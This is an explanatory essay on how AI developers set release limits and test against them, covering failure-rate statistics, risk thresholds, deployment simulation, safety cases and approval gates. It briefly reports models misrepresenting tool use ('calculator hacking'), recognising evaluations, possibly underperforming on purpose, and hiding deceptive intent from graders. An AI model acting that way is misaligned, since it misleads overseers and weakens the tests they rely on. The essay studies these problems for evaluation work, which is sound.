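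The result also depends on which sessions the testers count. Suppose they write 1,000 sessions full of ambiguous messages, and the assistant files an unauthorised form in 10 of them, which is ten times the limit. But if only 5% of real sessions are this ambiguous and the assistant never fails in the others, the rate in real use would be 1 in 2,000, which is within the limit. Difficult sessions are good for finding failures, but testers need a representative sample to estimate how many claimants would experience them.

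A company may be able to prevent some failures instead of tolerating them at some rate. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA to an assistant that reschedules meetings. In its example, a user books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and the assistant reveals this to colleagues when it emails them to move a meeting. The researchers wrote rules about what information may flow into which tool, which separate software would check before each action. In a formal model of the system, the rules prevented the leaks of private data that occurred without them, and the assistant could still reschedule meetings. The researchers had not yet built the software for a real product.

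Similar software could reject every filing command unless the claimant had pressed a button to approve that version of the form. This would prevent most of the failures described above, but a partner could still press the button on the claimant's behalf. Doshi and colleagues also warn that people stop paying attention to confirmation requests when they get too many. In the example, the company lets claimants approve the form in their own words because some of them struggle with forms, so it has to measure how often the assistant misunderstands them.

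### How OpenAI gets from a threat to a score

Leading AI companies tend to start with a short list of disasters and work out what capabilities a model would need to help cause one. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, noted that these companies did not describe in detail any structured method for finding hazards. Mylius found that System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) could identify causes of harm that a less structured analysis may miss, and suggested using it to check how much the companies' existing tests cover.

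OpenAI's threat model for biological weapons, for example, is that an AI could help novices make them, and its High capability threshold describes that ability. Automated tests can't measure this directly, so OpenAI tests knowledge and skills that should go along with it. Specialists write questions about five stages of making a weapon: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. OpenAI sets indicative thresholds for these tests in advance, which are scores that suggest the model may have reached the capability threshold.

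Testers try to draw out everything the model can do by using its most powerful settings and a version that rarely refuses. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, since people may later find better ways to use the model. The automated scores go into the Capabilities Report. If the Safety Advisory Group is still unsure, it can ask for a "deep dive", such as having human experts try to get dangerous help from the model. For the Safeguards Report, staff choose a measure and a target for each safeguard.

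Stelling and colleagues want companies to set in advance how effective their safeguards must be at a given level of model capability. In a hypothetical case, a company might decide that once a model scores 60% on laboratory troubleshooting, its filters must stop 99% of dangerous requests. If they could not, the company would pause.

Applying OpenAI's numbers takes a lot of judgement because the abilities they stand for are loosely defined. Under its May 2026 governance framework, OpenAI places a model in Tier 2 for cyber offence if the model gives "substantial capability uplift to small organizations" by removing obstacles to larger operations. A model could do this by working alone to run entire attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or to find and exploit "operationally relevant vulnerabilities". OpenAI calls its cyber tiers measurable, but two competent testers could look at the same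 results and disagree about whether the targets were reasonably hardened or the uplift was substantial.

OpenAI settles such questions by "holistic judgment", which includes considering how reliable the tests were. It also warns that some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold but cannot confirm that it has. OpenAI has not defined any tiers for harmful manipulation, such as election interference, and it thinks monitoring after release may be more useful than testing beforehand.

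Allowing some judgement is reasonable, since a test may turn out to be flawed and a fixed score would then give the wrong answer. But a company that decides what "substantial" means after seeing the results can easily choose a meaning that lets the model pass. All twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Many relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition.

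### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A capability threshold concerns what a model can do. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) discusses a more direct alternative, the risk threshold, which limits how likely and how severe the resulting harm may be. For example, a company might decide that releasing a model must not raise the yearly chance of a successful biological attack by more than 0.01 percentage points.

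Other industries already use risk thresholds. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. For each nuclear plant, British regulators consider a member of the public's annual risk of death unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

The main argument for risk thresholds is that they are defined by the harm itself. A company can apply the same risk threshold to deaths from hacking and deaths from pathogens, whereas it may unknowingly set its capability thresholds for the two at very different levels of danger. Setting a risk threshold in advance also makes it harder for executives to decide afterwards that whatever risk they find is acceptable.

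Nobody can estimate these risks reliably, because there have been few incidents to learn from and the risk depends on things a company can't test, such as how many people want to carry out an attack. Governments hold much of that information. A company also has an incentive to produce a low estimate, and outsiders would struggle to prove it wrong. Capability thresholds are easier to test, but a company may set them too strictly if it ignores other barriers to the harm, such as criminals having no access to the model.

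Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds. A company first defines the risk it will accept. It then maps how a model's abilities could lead to harm and estimates the level of ability at which the risk would become too high. That level becomes the capability threshold, and the company relies mainly on it to decide whether to release the model. The benefits company similarly worked back from five investigations to 1 session in 1,000, though its task was easier because it could count forms.

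Someone still has to choose the acceptable risk, and the choice varies even among industries with long safety records. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues report acceptable probabilities ranging from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year. The right number also depends on which risks it covers. The US once set separate limits of 30 in a million for the risks from debris, toxic release and blast during a rocket launch. It then replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which allows about the same total risk even though the number is higher.

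### No worse than the last version

A team that can't agree on an absolute limit may use a relative one, such as requiring each new model to be no worse than its predecessor. This avoids the argument about how much harm is acceptable. It can also protect people from a decline that an absolute limit would allow. If the assistant now files 40 unauthorised forms in 100,000 sessions, a limit of 100 would let the next version file twice as many.

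But tests are imprecise, so in practice "no worse" means worse by no more than some margin. If the margin is 10%, every version can be slightly worse than the last and still pass. If the number of unauthorised forms starts at 40, it could reach 94 by the ninth update and 104 by the tenth. The assistant would then be over its limit of 100, even though every version had passed the comparison with the one before.

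A company can avoid this by also keeping an absolute limit and by comparing each new version with a fixed one, such as its first release. Stating changes in absolute terms also helps. Koessler and colleagues point out that a 5% increase in heart attack deaths would mean far more additional deaths than a 5% increase in shark attack deaths.

Comparisons with competitors are riskier. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may lower its required safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities and no comparable protection. OpenAI must confirm that this has happened, conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. These conditions would slow a competitive decline in safeguards, but OpenAI could meet the last condition by keeping its safeguards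 slightly stronger than those of a rival whose standards kept falling. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry.

### Forecasting failures from real conversations

A limit on failures per session is hard to apply if the test sessions are unlike real ones. In June 2026 OpenAI published a method called deployment simulation, which replays real conversations using an unreleased model.

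*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes a way to forecast how often a new model will misbehave after release. The researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a user message. The new model writes the next reply. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour not yet listed. Another model then grades the replies for known kinds, such as lying about tool use, and the share of bad replies becomes the forecast. After release, the researchers run the same graders on real conversations to check the forecast.

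OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four releases in the GPT-5 series. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI fixed its forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the real rates, although it had updated the method after the model came out. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, for example, a forecast with that error would be either 15 or about 6.7 in 100,000.

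An error of this size matters when a model is close to its limit. Suppose the benefits company forecasts 80 unauthorised forms in 100,000 sessions, against a limit of 100. If the forecast is off by a factor of 1.5, the true figure could be as low as 53 or as high as 120. About half of OpenAI's forecasts were further off than that. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. OpenAI predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2, about 21 times as many.

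The method did better at predicting whether a problem would become more or less common. It got the direction right in 12 of the 13 cases where the rate of a type of banned content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. A standard OpenAI test, built from prompts that had caused problems before, was right in 7 of them.

A simple guess that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model was harder to beat. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour but no more accurate overall, partly because many of GPT-5.4's rates had barely changed. Where a rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer in 8 of 11 cases. So a company can use the method to spot a large change before release, but shouldn't rely on it to tell whether a model will cause 90 failures or 110.

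Williams and colleagues traced most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated setting and the real one. Tools are particularly difficult because replaying benefits sessions with a working filing tool would send real forms to the agency. In a separate experiment with coding sessions by OpenAI employees, the researchers had another model imitate the tools and gave it extra information, such as the code the employees had been working on and records of past tool responses. A model trying to pick out the real session then chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to chance, compared with 11.6% when the imitating model didn't have the extra information.

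A company launching its first product has no past conversations to replay, and outside researchers usually can't access a company's conversations. In a companion post, OpenAI examined whether outsiders could instead use WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. With WildChat's conversations, which were from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. That is accurate enough to show roughly which problems are common.

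### What a passing score can miss

Testers can only count what they can observe, which may differ from the harm. In the benefits test, they count forms with no message of approval. A form counts as approved when a tired claimant types "yes" to a page of figures they haven't read, but the claimant could still face an investigation if the figures are wrong. The company could improve its score by making the assistant press people harder for approval. Tests for biological weapons have a similar weakness. A model may correctly answer written questions about laboratory work but be little help to a novice doing the work. Studies with real people in laboratories come closer to the harm, but they take too many resources to repeat for every update.

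A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify its own conversations as tests or real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the conversations in each traditional test set as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations and 5.12% of simulated ones. Obvious clues such as exam-style questions seem to have given the tests away. Recognising a test when asked doesn't show that a model would notice one unprompted and act on it. But in tests designed to reveal scheming, GPT-5.2 mentioned in its reasoning that it was being evaluated in 26.8% of runs, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. If a model can deliberately underperform, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for testers to find a way round this or assume a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability.

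Replaying real conversations removes most of the clues that a model is being tested, but it rarely finds uncommon failures. OpenAI does not expect to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations probably won't appear in a sample of a million, so experts still have to try to provoke it. The graders can also miss deception if a model's written reasoning stops revealing what it intends to do.

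Wrong advice about entitlement may be harder to detect than any of these failures. When the assistant wrongly tells someone they can't claim a benefit, the conversation looks normal. The claimant says thank you and leaves, and nobody complains. To notice the mistake, a grader would need to know the benefit rules and the claimant's full circumstances, and the claimant may not have mentioned a relevant detail because the assistant never asked.

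The company can test for this failure if it works out the right answers first. Welfare advisers could invent claimants, including some with irregular earnings or shared custody of a child, and decide what each is entitled to. Testers would play these claimants, giving details only when asked, and count how often the assistant turned away someone who should have claimed. The company could then set a limit on that rate, as it did for unauthorised filing. The test would cover only circumstances the advisers had thought of, so a version that passed could still turn away everyone in a situation they had left out.

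## How much evidence a pass or a fail needs

The company behind the benefits assistant now has a test for unauthorised filing and a limit of 1 in 1,000 sessions. Suppose the assistant never files a form without permission in 1,000 test sessions. The measured rate is zero, but the true rate, which claimants would experience over millions of sessions, could still be over the limit. An assistant with a true rate of 0.2%, twice the limit, behaves properly in 99.8% of sessions, so its chance of behaving properly in all 1,000 is 0.998^1000, or about 14%.

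Releasing that assistant would be a false pass, because it is worse than the limit. The opposite mistake, a false block, is stopping a model that is better than the limit. A stricter rule makes false passes rarer and false blocks more common. The company has to test more to reduce both.

### Allowing no failures

In the simplest test, the assistant passes only if it gets through every session without a failure. Call the true failure rate p and the number of sessions n. If the sessions are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. The company wants an assistant at the limit to have only a 5% chance of passing, so it sets

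(1 − p)^n = 0.05

and solves for n:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

When p is 0.001, n is 2,994.2, so the company needs 2,995 sessions without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below 0.1%. For small rates, dividing 3 by the limit gives nearly the same answer.

This test blocks many good assistants. An assistant with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has about a 22% chance of a clean run (0.9995^2,995), so it fails the test about 78% of the time. To pass 95% of the time, an assistant would need a true failure rate of about 1 in 58,000, nearly 60 times lower than the limit.

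The 95% means that an assistant at or over the limit would fail at least 95% of the time. It is easy to misread as a 95% chance that an assistant that passed is within the limit. Suppose the company tests 100 versions, of which 80 are just over the limit and 20 are at half of it. About 4 of the 80 would pass, along with 4 or 5 of the 20, so nearly half of the versions that passed would be over the limit.

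### Allowing some failures in a larger test

Now suppose the company runs 20,000 sessions and finds 10 unauthorised forms, a measured rate of 0.05%. To find the upper bound, the testers look for the true rate at which they would see 10 or fewer failures only 5% of the time. That rate is about 0.085%, which is below the limit, so the assistant passes. An assistant that failed once in the small test of 2,995 sessions would be held back, because its upper bound would be about 0.16%.

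With more sessions, the company can allow some failures and still keep false passes rare:

| Sessions | Most failures allowed | Chance that an assistant at the limit passes | Chance that an assistant at half the limit fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,995 | 0 | 5% | 78% |
| 20,000 | 12 | 4% | 21% |
| 40,000 | 29 | 4% | 2% |

An assistant with a true rate of 0.09%, only slightly below the limit, would still fail the 20,000-session test about 91% of the time. To pass reliably, a developer has to build an assistant with a rate well below the limit or run a very large test.

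### When the sessions mislead

These figures assume that the sessions are representative of real use and independent, meaning that one result does not help predict another. Suppose the testers reached 20,000 sessions by writing 200 conversations and running each one 100 times. If every run of a given conversation has the same result, the company has only 200 independent results. Even with no failures, the upper bound would be about 1.5%, or 15 times the limit.

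Repeating a conversation usually adds some evidence. To estimate how much, statisticians divide the number of sessions by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of times each conversation runs and ρ is the correlation between its results. With 100 repeats and a correlation of only 0.05, the 20,000 sessions provide as much evidence as about 3,400 independent ones. Sessions can also be correlated for reasons that are harder to see. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), which proposes a method for testing AI agents, points out that a provider may return stored answers to identical requests or update the model halfway through a test.

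Unrepresentative test sessions are a worse problem because running more of them doesn't help. Suppose 1% of real claimants share a phone with a partner, the testers never thought of this, and the assistant files without permission in a fifth of those sessions. This group alone would produce an overall rate of 0.2%, twice the limit, however many ordinary sessions the assistant had passed.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar case. During limited internal use, a model trained for long tasks failed in new ways that the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and added monitoring of the model's whole course of action before restoring limited access.

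Grading mistakes can also change the result. If graders catch only 80% of unauthorised forms, the upper bound rises from 0.085% to about 0.106%, and an assistant that seemed to pass is no longer clearly within the limit.

### Pass, fail and inconclusive

A test with two verdicts has to count weak evidence as a pass or a fail. Bhardwaj's method, published in March 2026, adds a third verdict. Testers calculate a 95% confidence interval, a range of true rates reasonably consistent with the results. The agent passes if the whole interval is within the limit and fails if all of it is outside. If the interval crosses the limit, the result is inconclusive.

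For the benefits assistant, 20,000 sessions could lead to any of the three:

| Unauthorised forms | Measured rate | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05% | 0.027% to 0.092% | Pass |
| 16 | 0.08% | 0.049% to 0.130% | Inconclusive |
| 30 | 0.15% | 0.105% to 0.214% | Fail |

The upper end for 10 failures is a little higher than the 0.085% above because this interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, instead of 5% at one end.

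Testing a limit on a common event takes far fewer sessions. In Bhardwaj's example, an agent succeeds in 90% of its runs and has to show that its true rate is at least 85%, the same limit the benefits product owner set for completed tasks. The interval is roughly 79% to 96% after 50 runs and 83% to 94% after 100, so both results are inconclusive. After 200 runs, the lower end reaches 85.1% and the agent passes.

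AgentAssay turns these verdicts into a release gate. The software deploys the agent if the agent passes every test scenario and the tests have covered enough of its behaviour, such as the tools it can use. It blocks the agent if any scenario fails. If a result is inconclusive or coverage is too low, a person decides. Bhardwaj's reason is that teams may be willing to accept an inconclusive result with human oversight. But a team can configure the software to treat an inconclusive result as a warning instead of a failure, and then weak evidence may no longer delay a release.

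The statistics behind the three verdicts are well established, but Bhardwaj hasn't yet shown that the gate catches agents that have become worse. The experiments covered five models and 7,605 runs in online shopping, customer support and coding. In the main comparison every agent kept a pass rate of 100%, so there was no decline to detect. A separate technique, which compares patterns such as tool use and length of output, detected changes in behaviour 86% of the time, but these may be harmless. Bhardwaj says experiments with deliberately worsened agents are still in preparation.

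### Agreeing the limits before seeing the results

An inconclusive result gives everyone a reason to reinterpret the limit in their own favour. *EnterpriseVal* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, September 2026) proposes a method in which the business owner, the model owner and the risk staff overseeing them agree on the limits before they see any results.

Each measure has two limits. The outer limit is the minimum for any use, and the inner limit is the minimum for expanding use without extra controls. The decision depends on the less favourable end of the confidence interval. If that end misses the outer limit on any measure, the organisation rejects the system. If it clears every outer limit but misses an inner one, the organisation approves the system conditionally, perhaps with more human review or a narrower use, and sets a date for reaching the inner limit. If it clears every inner limit, the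 organisation can expand the system's use. When an interval spans both limits, however, Ali and colleagues recommend collecting more samples before deciding.

They tried parts of this at a global bank. In one project, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's Llama 4 drafted sections of credit memos, and people graded the drafts. Unsupported statements made up 1.6% of Gemini's sentences and 3.2% of Llama's, both under the inner limit of 5% and the outer limit of 10%. In a check against the bank's credit policy, Gemini found 80% of the required items. The inner limit required more than 80%, so Gemini's approval was conditional under the rule.

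Ali and colleagues admit that this distinction is meaningless without an interval, and the bank had not recorded how many items the graders checked. If they checked 100, the interval would run from about 71% to 87%, which starts below the outer limit of 75% and ends well above the inner one. The credit memo results therefore show how the gate works, but not that either model deserved to pass. Of the other two projects, one had no results yet, and the other relied on estimated working hours and did not grade accuracy. The paper also claims that such gates lead to fewer approvals that organisations later reverse, but nobody has tested this.

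Writing the limits down first was still useful because it exposed two problems. One plan would have let a model grade its own errors, and a limit meant to be stricter allowed more irrelevant text than the looser one.

The parties should also agree in advance how many sessions to run and when to stop. An assistant exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing the zero-failure test once, but about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. A team that reruns a failed test until it passes loses most of the test's protection. Testers who want to stop early can use a sequential test, which AgentAssay includes. They check the evidence after every run but stop only when it crosses a boundary they set beforehand.

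### Who has to prove what

When a result is inconclusive, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. With 16 unauthorised forms in 20,000 sessions, the release is delayed if the company has to show that the assistant is within the limit, but goes ahead if objectors have to show that it is over the limit.

The burden of proof also affects how much testing a company will want to do. Suppose the burden falls on the objectors, and the company runs only 1,000 sessions. It would take 4 failures to show with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is over the 0.1% limit, and an assistant that fails at twice the limit would produce that many only about 14% of the time. A company that wants to release its product would therefore do best to test very little. If the burden falls on the company, it has a reason to test more, because even a good assistant will probably fail a small test.

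A single method can place the burden of proof differently in different checks. When AgentAssay compares an agent with a fixed limit, the agent passes only if there is evidence that it is good enough. When it compares a new version with the old one, the new version passes if the test finds no decline and was large enough that it would probably have found one.

It makes sense for developers to bear the burden of proof, since they build the model, control the evidence and gain from the release. But they may never be able to prove that a model is safe, and meanwhile people would go without something useful. For the benefits assistant, the burden could reasonably vary with the type of failure. The company might release a version whose completion rate is uncertain and monitor it, because most claimants can try again. A false declaration to a government agency is much harder to undo, so the company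 should have to show that the rate of false declarations is within the limit before release.

Anthropic accepted a version of this burden when it launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Under its policy, the third AI Safety Level, ASL-3, set safeguards for models that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but it could no longer rule it out, as it had for every earlier model. It activated the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, including filters that blocked dangerous requests about such weapons and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights. It did rule out the need for the next level, ASL-4.

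Doubt was enough to trigger the safeguards but didn't stop the release, which went ahead the same day. This made the burden easier for Anthropic to accept. If later evidence had shown that Opus 4 was below the threshold, the company could have relaxed the safeguards after losing some money and frustrating some legitimate users. Refusing to release the model would have cost far more. OpenAI acted on similar doubt when it tightened its safeguards for Astra.

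OpenAI has since suggested that the whole industry should work this way. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a starting point for shared safety standards. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they want AI companies to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes, with safeguards required before each step up. Such a rule would put the burden on developers, though someone would still have to judge whether the safeguards were good enough.

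### Harms too rare to sample

The benefits company can count unauthorised forms because it can run thousands of sessions cheaply and a dummy form hurts nobody. Counting failures doesn't work when a single failure could kill thousands of people. To show that fewer than 1 in 10 million conversations give someone decisive help with a biological attack, a company would need about 30 million test conversations without a failure under the zero-failure rule. If the model then handled a billion conversations a week, a rate just under that limit could still mean almost 100 such failures a week. Showing that the rate is low enough to be reassuring would take billions of test conversations.

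Attackers also try one wording after another until something works, and then they may share it, so their attempts aren't a random sample. A filter that misses 1 in 10,000 ordinary attempts could fail almost every time against someone who has found the right wording.

Aviation has the same difficulty with its limit of 1 catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours. A manufacturer would need to fly about 3 billion hours without such a failure to show that a plane meets this limit, which would take a single plane around 340,000 years. Manufacturers instead test the parts, work out how they could fail together, and use this evidence to argue that the whole plane is safe enough.

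### What a safety case adds

A safety case is the written form of such an argument. It divides a main claim into smaller claims and gives evidence for each, so a reviewer can see which claim is weakest. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework required safety cases for some models. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as applying to a given context, so one written for internal use would not justify a public release. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that governments encourage AI companies to produce and share safety cases, and consider using them to check compliance with future regulation.

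*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of argument that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The simplest is that the system is unable to cause one. If it might be able to, the developer can argue that outside controls would stop it, or that it can be trusted not to cause harm despite being able to. The fourth, meant for much more powerful systems, relies on the judgement of AI advisers that have proved credible. Once a model could automate enough AI research, Anthropic's 2025 policy required the company to make a similar argument, an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks from models pursuing misaligned goals to acceptable levels (*All the lab's AI safety plans*, 2025).

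A structured argument can support a much lower failure rate than sampling alone could. Suppose a company claims that its safeguards let through fewer than 1 in a million requests for help with a weapon. Testing this directly would take about 3 million attempts without a failure. But if three safeguards each let through at most 1 request in 100, and they fail independently, the combined rate is at most 1 in a million. Showing that one safeguard meets its limit takes 299 attempts without a failure, so the company needs only about 900 for all three.

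The claimed rate is correct only if the safeguards fail independently. A request written in an obscure code might get past all three for the same reason, and in the worst case the combined failure rate would be 1 in 100, which is 10,000 times higher than claimed. The calculation cannot show whether the failures are independent, but a safety case makes the assumption explicit, so reviewers can look for a trick that defeats every safeguard at once.

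People can also write a long safety case that only justifies what they already believe. In 2006 a British military plane, a Nimrod, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who prepared the plane's safety case had missed the danger, partly because they assumed the plane was safe anyway. An AI company under pressure to launch could easily make the same mistake.

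OpenAI argues in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

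OpenAI's training safety guidelines require a colleague to write a dissent report, according to 卜's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The colleague looks for flaws in the safety case and estimates the risk separately, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case. Any one of them can veto the training run, but this veto does not apply to releases. If someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI is supposed to have a plan ready to pause every affected run immediately.

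## Combining the limits of several parties

One refusal is enough to stop a release with several gates, as with OpenAI's veto over training runs. Each new gate may catch a failure that the others would miss, but it may also stop a good model by mistake.

### How false blocks add up

Suppose ten parties each have a gate, and each gate has a 5% chance of wrongly blocking a model that is within all ten limits. If the gates make their mistakes independently, such a model passes all ten with probability 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the company stops about 40% of its good models. The share stopped would be 5% if the gates always made their mistakes on the same models, and 50% if no two gates ever wrongly blocked the same model. Gates that use the same test sessions will probably make some of the same mistakes.

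False passes don't add up as parties add gates, because a model that breaks the safety team's limit still has to get past that team's gate. Nine more gates can only make its release less likely.

Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, worked out how combining limits affects releases at Spotify, which tests app changes on some of its users. Spotify releases a change only if at least one measure of success improves and every "guardrail" measure stays within an agreed margin. If each of ten independent guardrails has an 80% chance of passing a harmless change, the change passes all ten less than 11% of the time. To wrongly block no more than 5% of good models across ten gates, each gate can wrongly block only 0.5%, which requires larger tests.

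A company can also use fewer gates. Ali and colleagues admit that their method rejects more systems as the number of gated measures grows, and recommend gating only measures tied to a material harm.

### When one approval is enough

Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, compared organisations where every reviewer must approve a project to those where one approval is enough. They had whole economies in mind. In a market, one firm can take up an idea that another has turned down, while in a bureaucracy one refusal can stop it.

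Suppose each reviewer approves 90% of good models and 20% of bad ones, and the reviewers judge independently:

| Rule | Good models approved | Bad models approved |
|---|---|---|
| A single reviewer decides | 90% | 20% |
| Both of two must approve | 81% | 4% |
| Either of two is enough | 99% | 36% |
| Two of three must approve | 97% | 10% |

Whether to require approval from both reviewers or from either one depends on what to do when they disagree, as Sah and Stiglitz explain in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985). With 100 good models and 100 bad ones, the two reviewers would disagree about 18 of the good and 32 of the bad. If a bad release does as much harm as a good one does good, the company should reject all 50. If a good release does twice as much good as a bad one does harm, it should accept all 50. For a model that might help someone make a weapon, a bad release would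 do so much harm that both reviewers should have to approve.

These reviewers all answer the same question, but the parties to a release often don't. The benefits assistant's product owner may be pleased with its completion rate and know nothing about unauthorised forms, so the owner's approval can't make up for the safety team's refusal. Sah and Stiglitz's comparison is more useful within a single gate, where a company could, for example, ask three security experts to examine the same safeguard and require two to approve it.

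### Why vetoes favour the current model

*Veto Players* (Tsebelis, 2002), a book about political institutions, defines a veto player as anyone who must agree before the status quo can change. As veto players become more numerous or further apart in their preferences, fewer proposals can satisfy them all, and large changes become impossible. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000) gives the European Union as an example. Change was slow while every government could block a law. After the Single European Act of 1987 introduced qualified majority voting, the member states passed hundreds of laws and completed the single market within five years.

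In an AI release, the status quo is usually the model already in use, which may never have passed the new gates. Suppose a bank's chatbot gives wrong answers in 3% of conversations and its successor would in 2%. If the limit is 1%, the gate blocks the successor and customers keep the worse chatbot. Tsebelis does not say whether stability is good, because that depends on whether the status quo is good.

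Tsebelis shows that adding a veto player whose preferences lie between those of the existing players doesn't make change harder, because any proposal that satisfies them also satisfies the new player. If the safety team allows unauthorised forms in at most 0.1% of sessions, a department that would tolerate 0.2% adds no obstacle, provided it relies on the same test result. If the department runs its own test, it can still block a good assistant by mistake.

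Tsebelis also points out that whoever makes the proposal has influence, because they can pick the option they like best among those the veto holders would accept. In an AI company, the proposer is probably the development team, which chooses the version to submit. Its advantage shrinks as more parties hold vetoes, because it has fewer acceptable versions to choose from.

### Searching for a mix that everyone accepts

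Sometimes no single version of a model satisfies every party, but a mixture does. For example, a company could send 90% of requests to a powerful model and 10% to a more cautious one. In *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026) study how to find such a mixture, which they call a lottery, when the parties answer only yes or no.

In their model, there are n stakeholders and m versions. Each stakeholder gives every version a value between 0 and 1 and has a minimum acceptable value, τ. If the company sends a share x₁ of sessions to version 1, x₂ to version 2 and so on, a stakeholder who values those versions at u₁, u₂ and so on accepts the mixture when

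x₁u₁ + x₂u₂ + … + xₘuₘ ≥ τ

The company doesn't know the values or the minimum. It can only propose a mixture and ask each stakeholder whether they would accept it. The company has to find a mixture that everyone accepts or show that none exists.

Yes-or-no answers are enough because a stakeholder's answer changes only once as the company shifts sessions from a version they reject to one they accept. The company can find this turning point by repeatedly halving the range, and m − 1 turning points are enough to work out every mixture that stakeholder would accept. The company then proposes a mixture that fits everything it has learned so far. If a stakeholder objects, it works out their turning points and proposes another mixture.

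Choo and colleagues proved that this procedure always gives the right answer. The number of questions grows at most in proportion to n² + nm log(1/ε), where ε is the smallest step in which the values and minimums can differ. Because of the logarithm, greater precision requires relatively few extra questions. A randomised version needs fewer questions on average when stakeholders greatly outnumber versions, but for any method that is always right, the number of questions must grow at least in proportion to the number of stakeholders.

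If no mixture works, the company can identify a group of at most m parties whose demands conflict, without asking any more questions. With two versions, the group is one or two parties. The company then knows whom to talk to and that it needs a new version or a different limit.

The result requires stakeholders to answer honestly and consistently, judge a mixture by its average, and already have their minimum standards. Their values must also come in steps of a fixed size. Choo and colleagues proved that without such steps, no finite number of questions would always be enough. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), which treats minimum standards as a collective choice, describes choosing the measures and the limits together as an open problem.

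### Mixing two versions of the benefits assistant

Suppose the benefits company has two earlier versions of its assistant, and knows their true rates:

| | Tasks completed | Sessions with an unauthorised form |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | At least 85% | At most 0.1% |
| Version A | 92% | 0.14% |
| Version B | 80% | 0.02% |

A files too many unauthorised forms and B completes too few tasks, so neither can pass alone. Let q be the share of sessions that go to A. The product owner's limit requires

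92q + 80(1 − q) ≥ 85, so q ≥ 5/12, or about 42%

and the safety and legal teams' limit requires

0.14q + 0.02(1 − q) ≤ 0.10, so q ≤ 2/3, or about 67%

Any share in this range meets both limits on average. An even split completes 86% of tasks and files unauthorised forms in 0.08% of sessions.

The company could find this split without knowing anyone's limit. The product owner would accept A alone and reject B alone, while the safety team would do the reverse. The company would then propose an even split, which both would accept. If the safety team's limit were 0.06%, q could be at most a third, and no mixture would satisfy both parties.

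Claimants have a strong objection to the even split. Those whose sessions go to A face a 0.14% risk of an unauthorised form, which is above the limit and seven times the risk with B. In 100,000 sessions, A would file 70 of the 80 unauthorised forms. The lower risk for claimants sent to B does not help someone under investigation for fraud because of a form A filed.

The company could reply that it assigns sessions at random, so everyone starts with the same 0.08% risk. It could also point out that a single version's rate is an average too, and may hide a much higher risk for some people, such as those who share a phone with a partner. But the company knows that A breaks the limit, and it would be exposing people to A to complete more tasks when it has a safer version available. If it also kept returning claimants on the same version to avoid confusing them, the same people would bear the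 extra risk every time.

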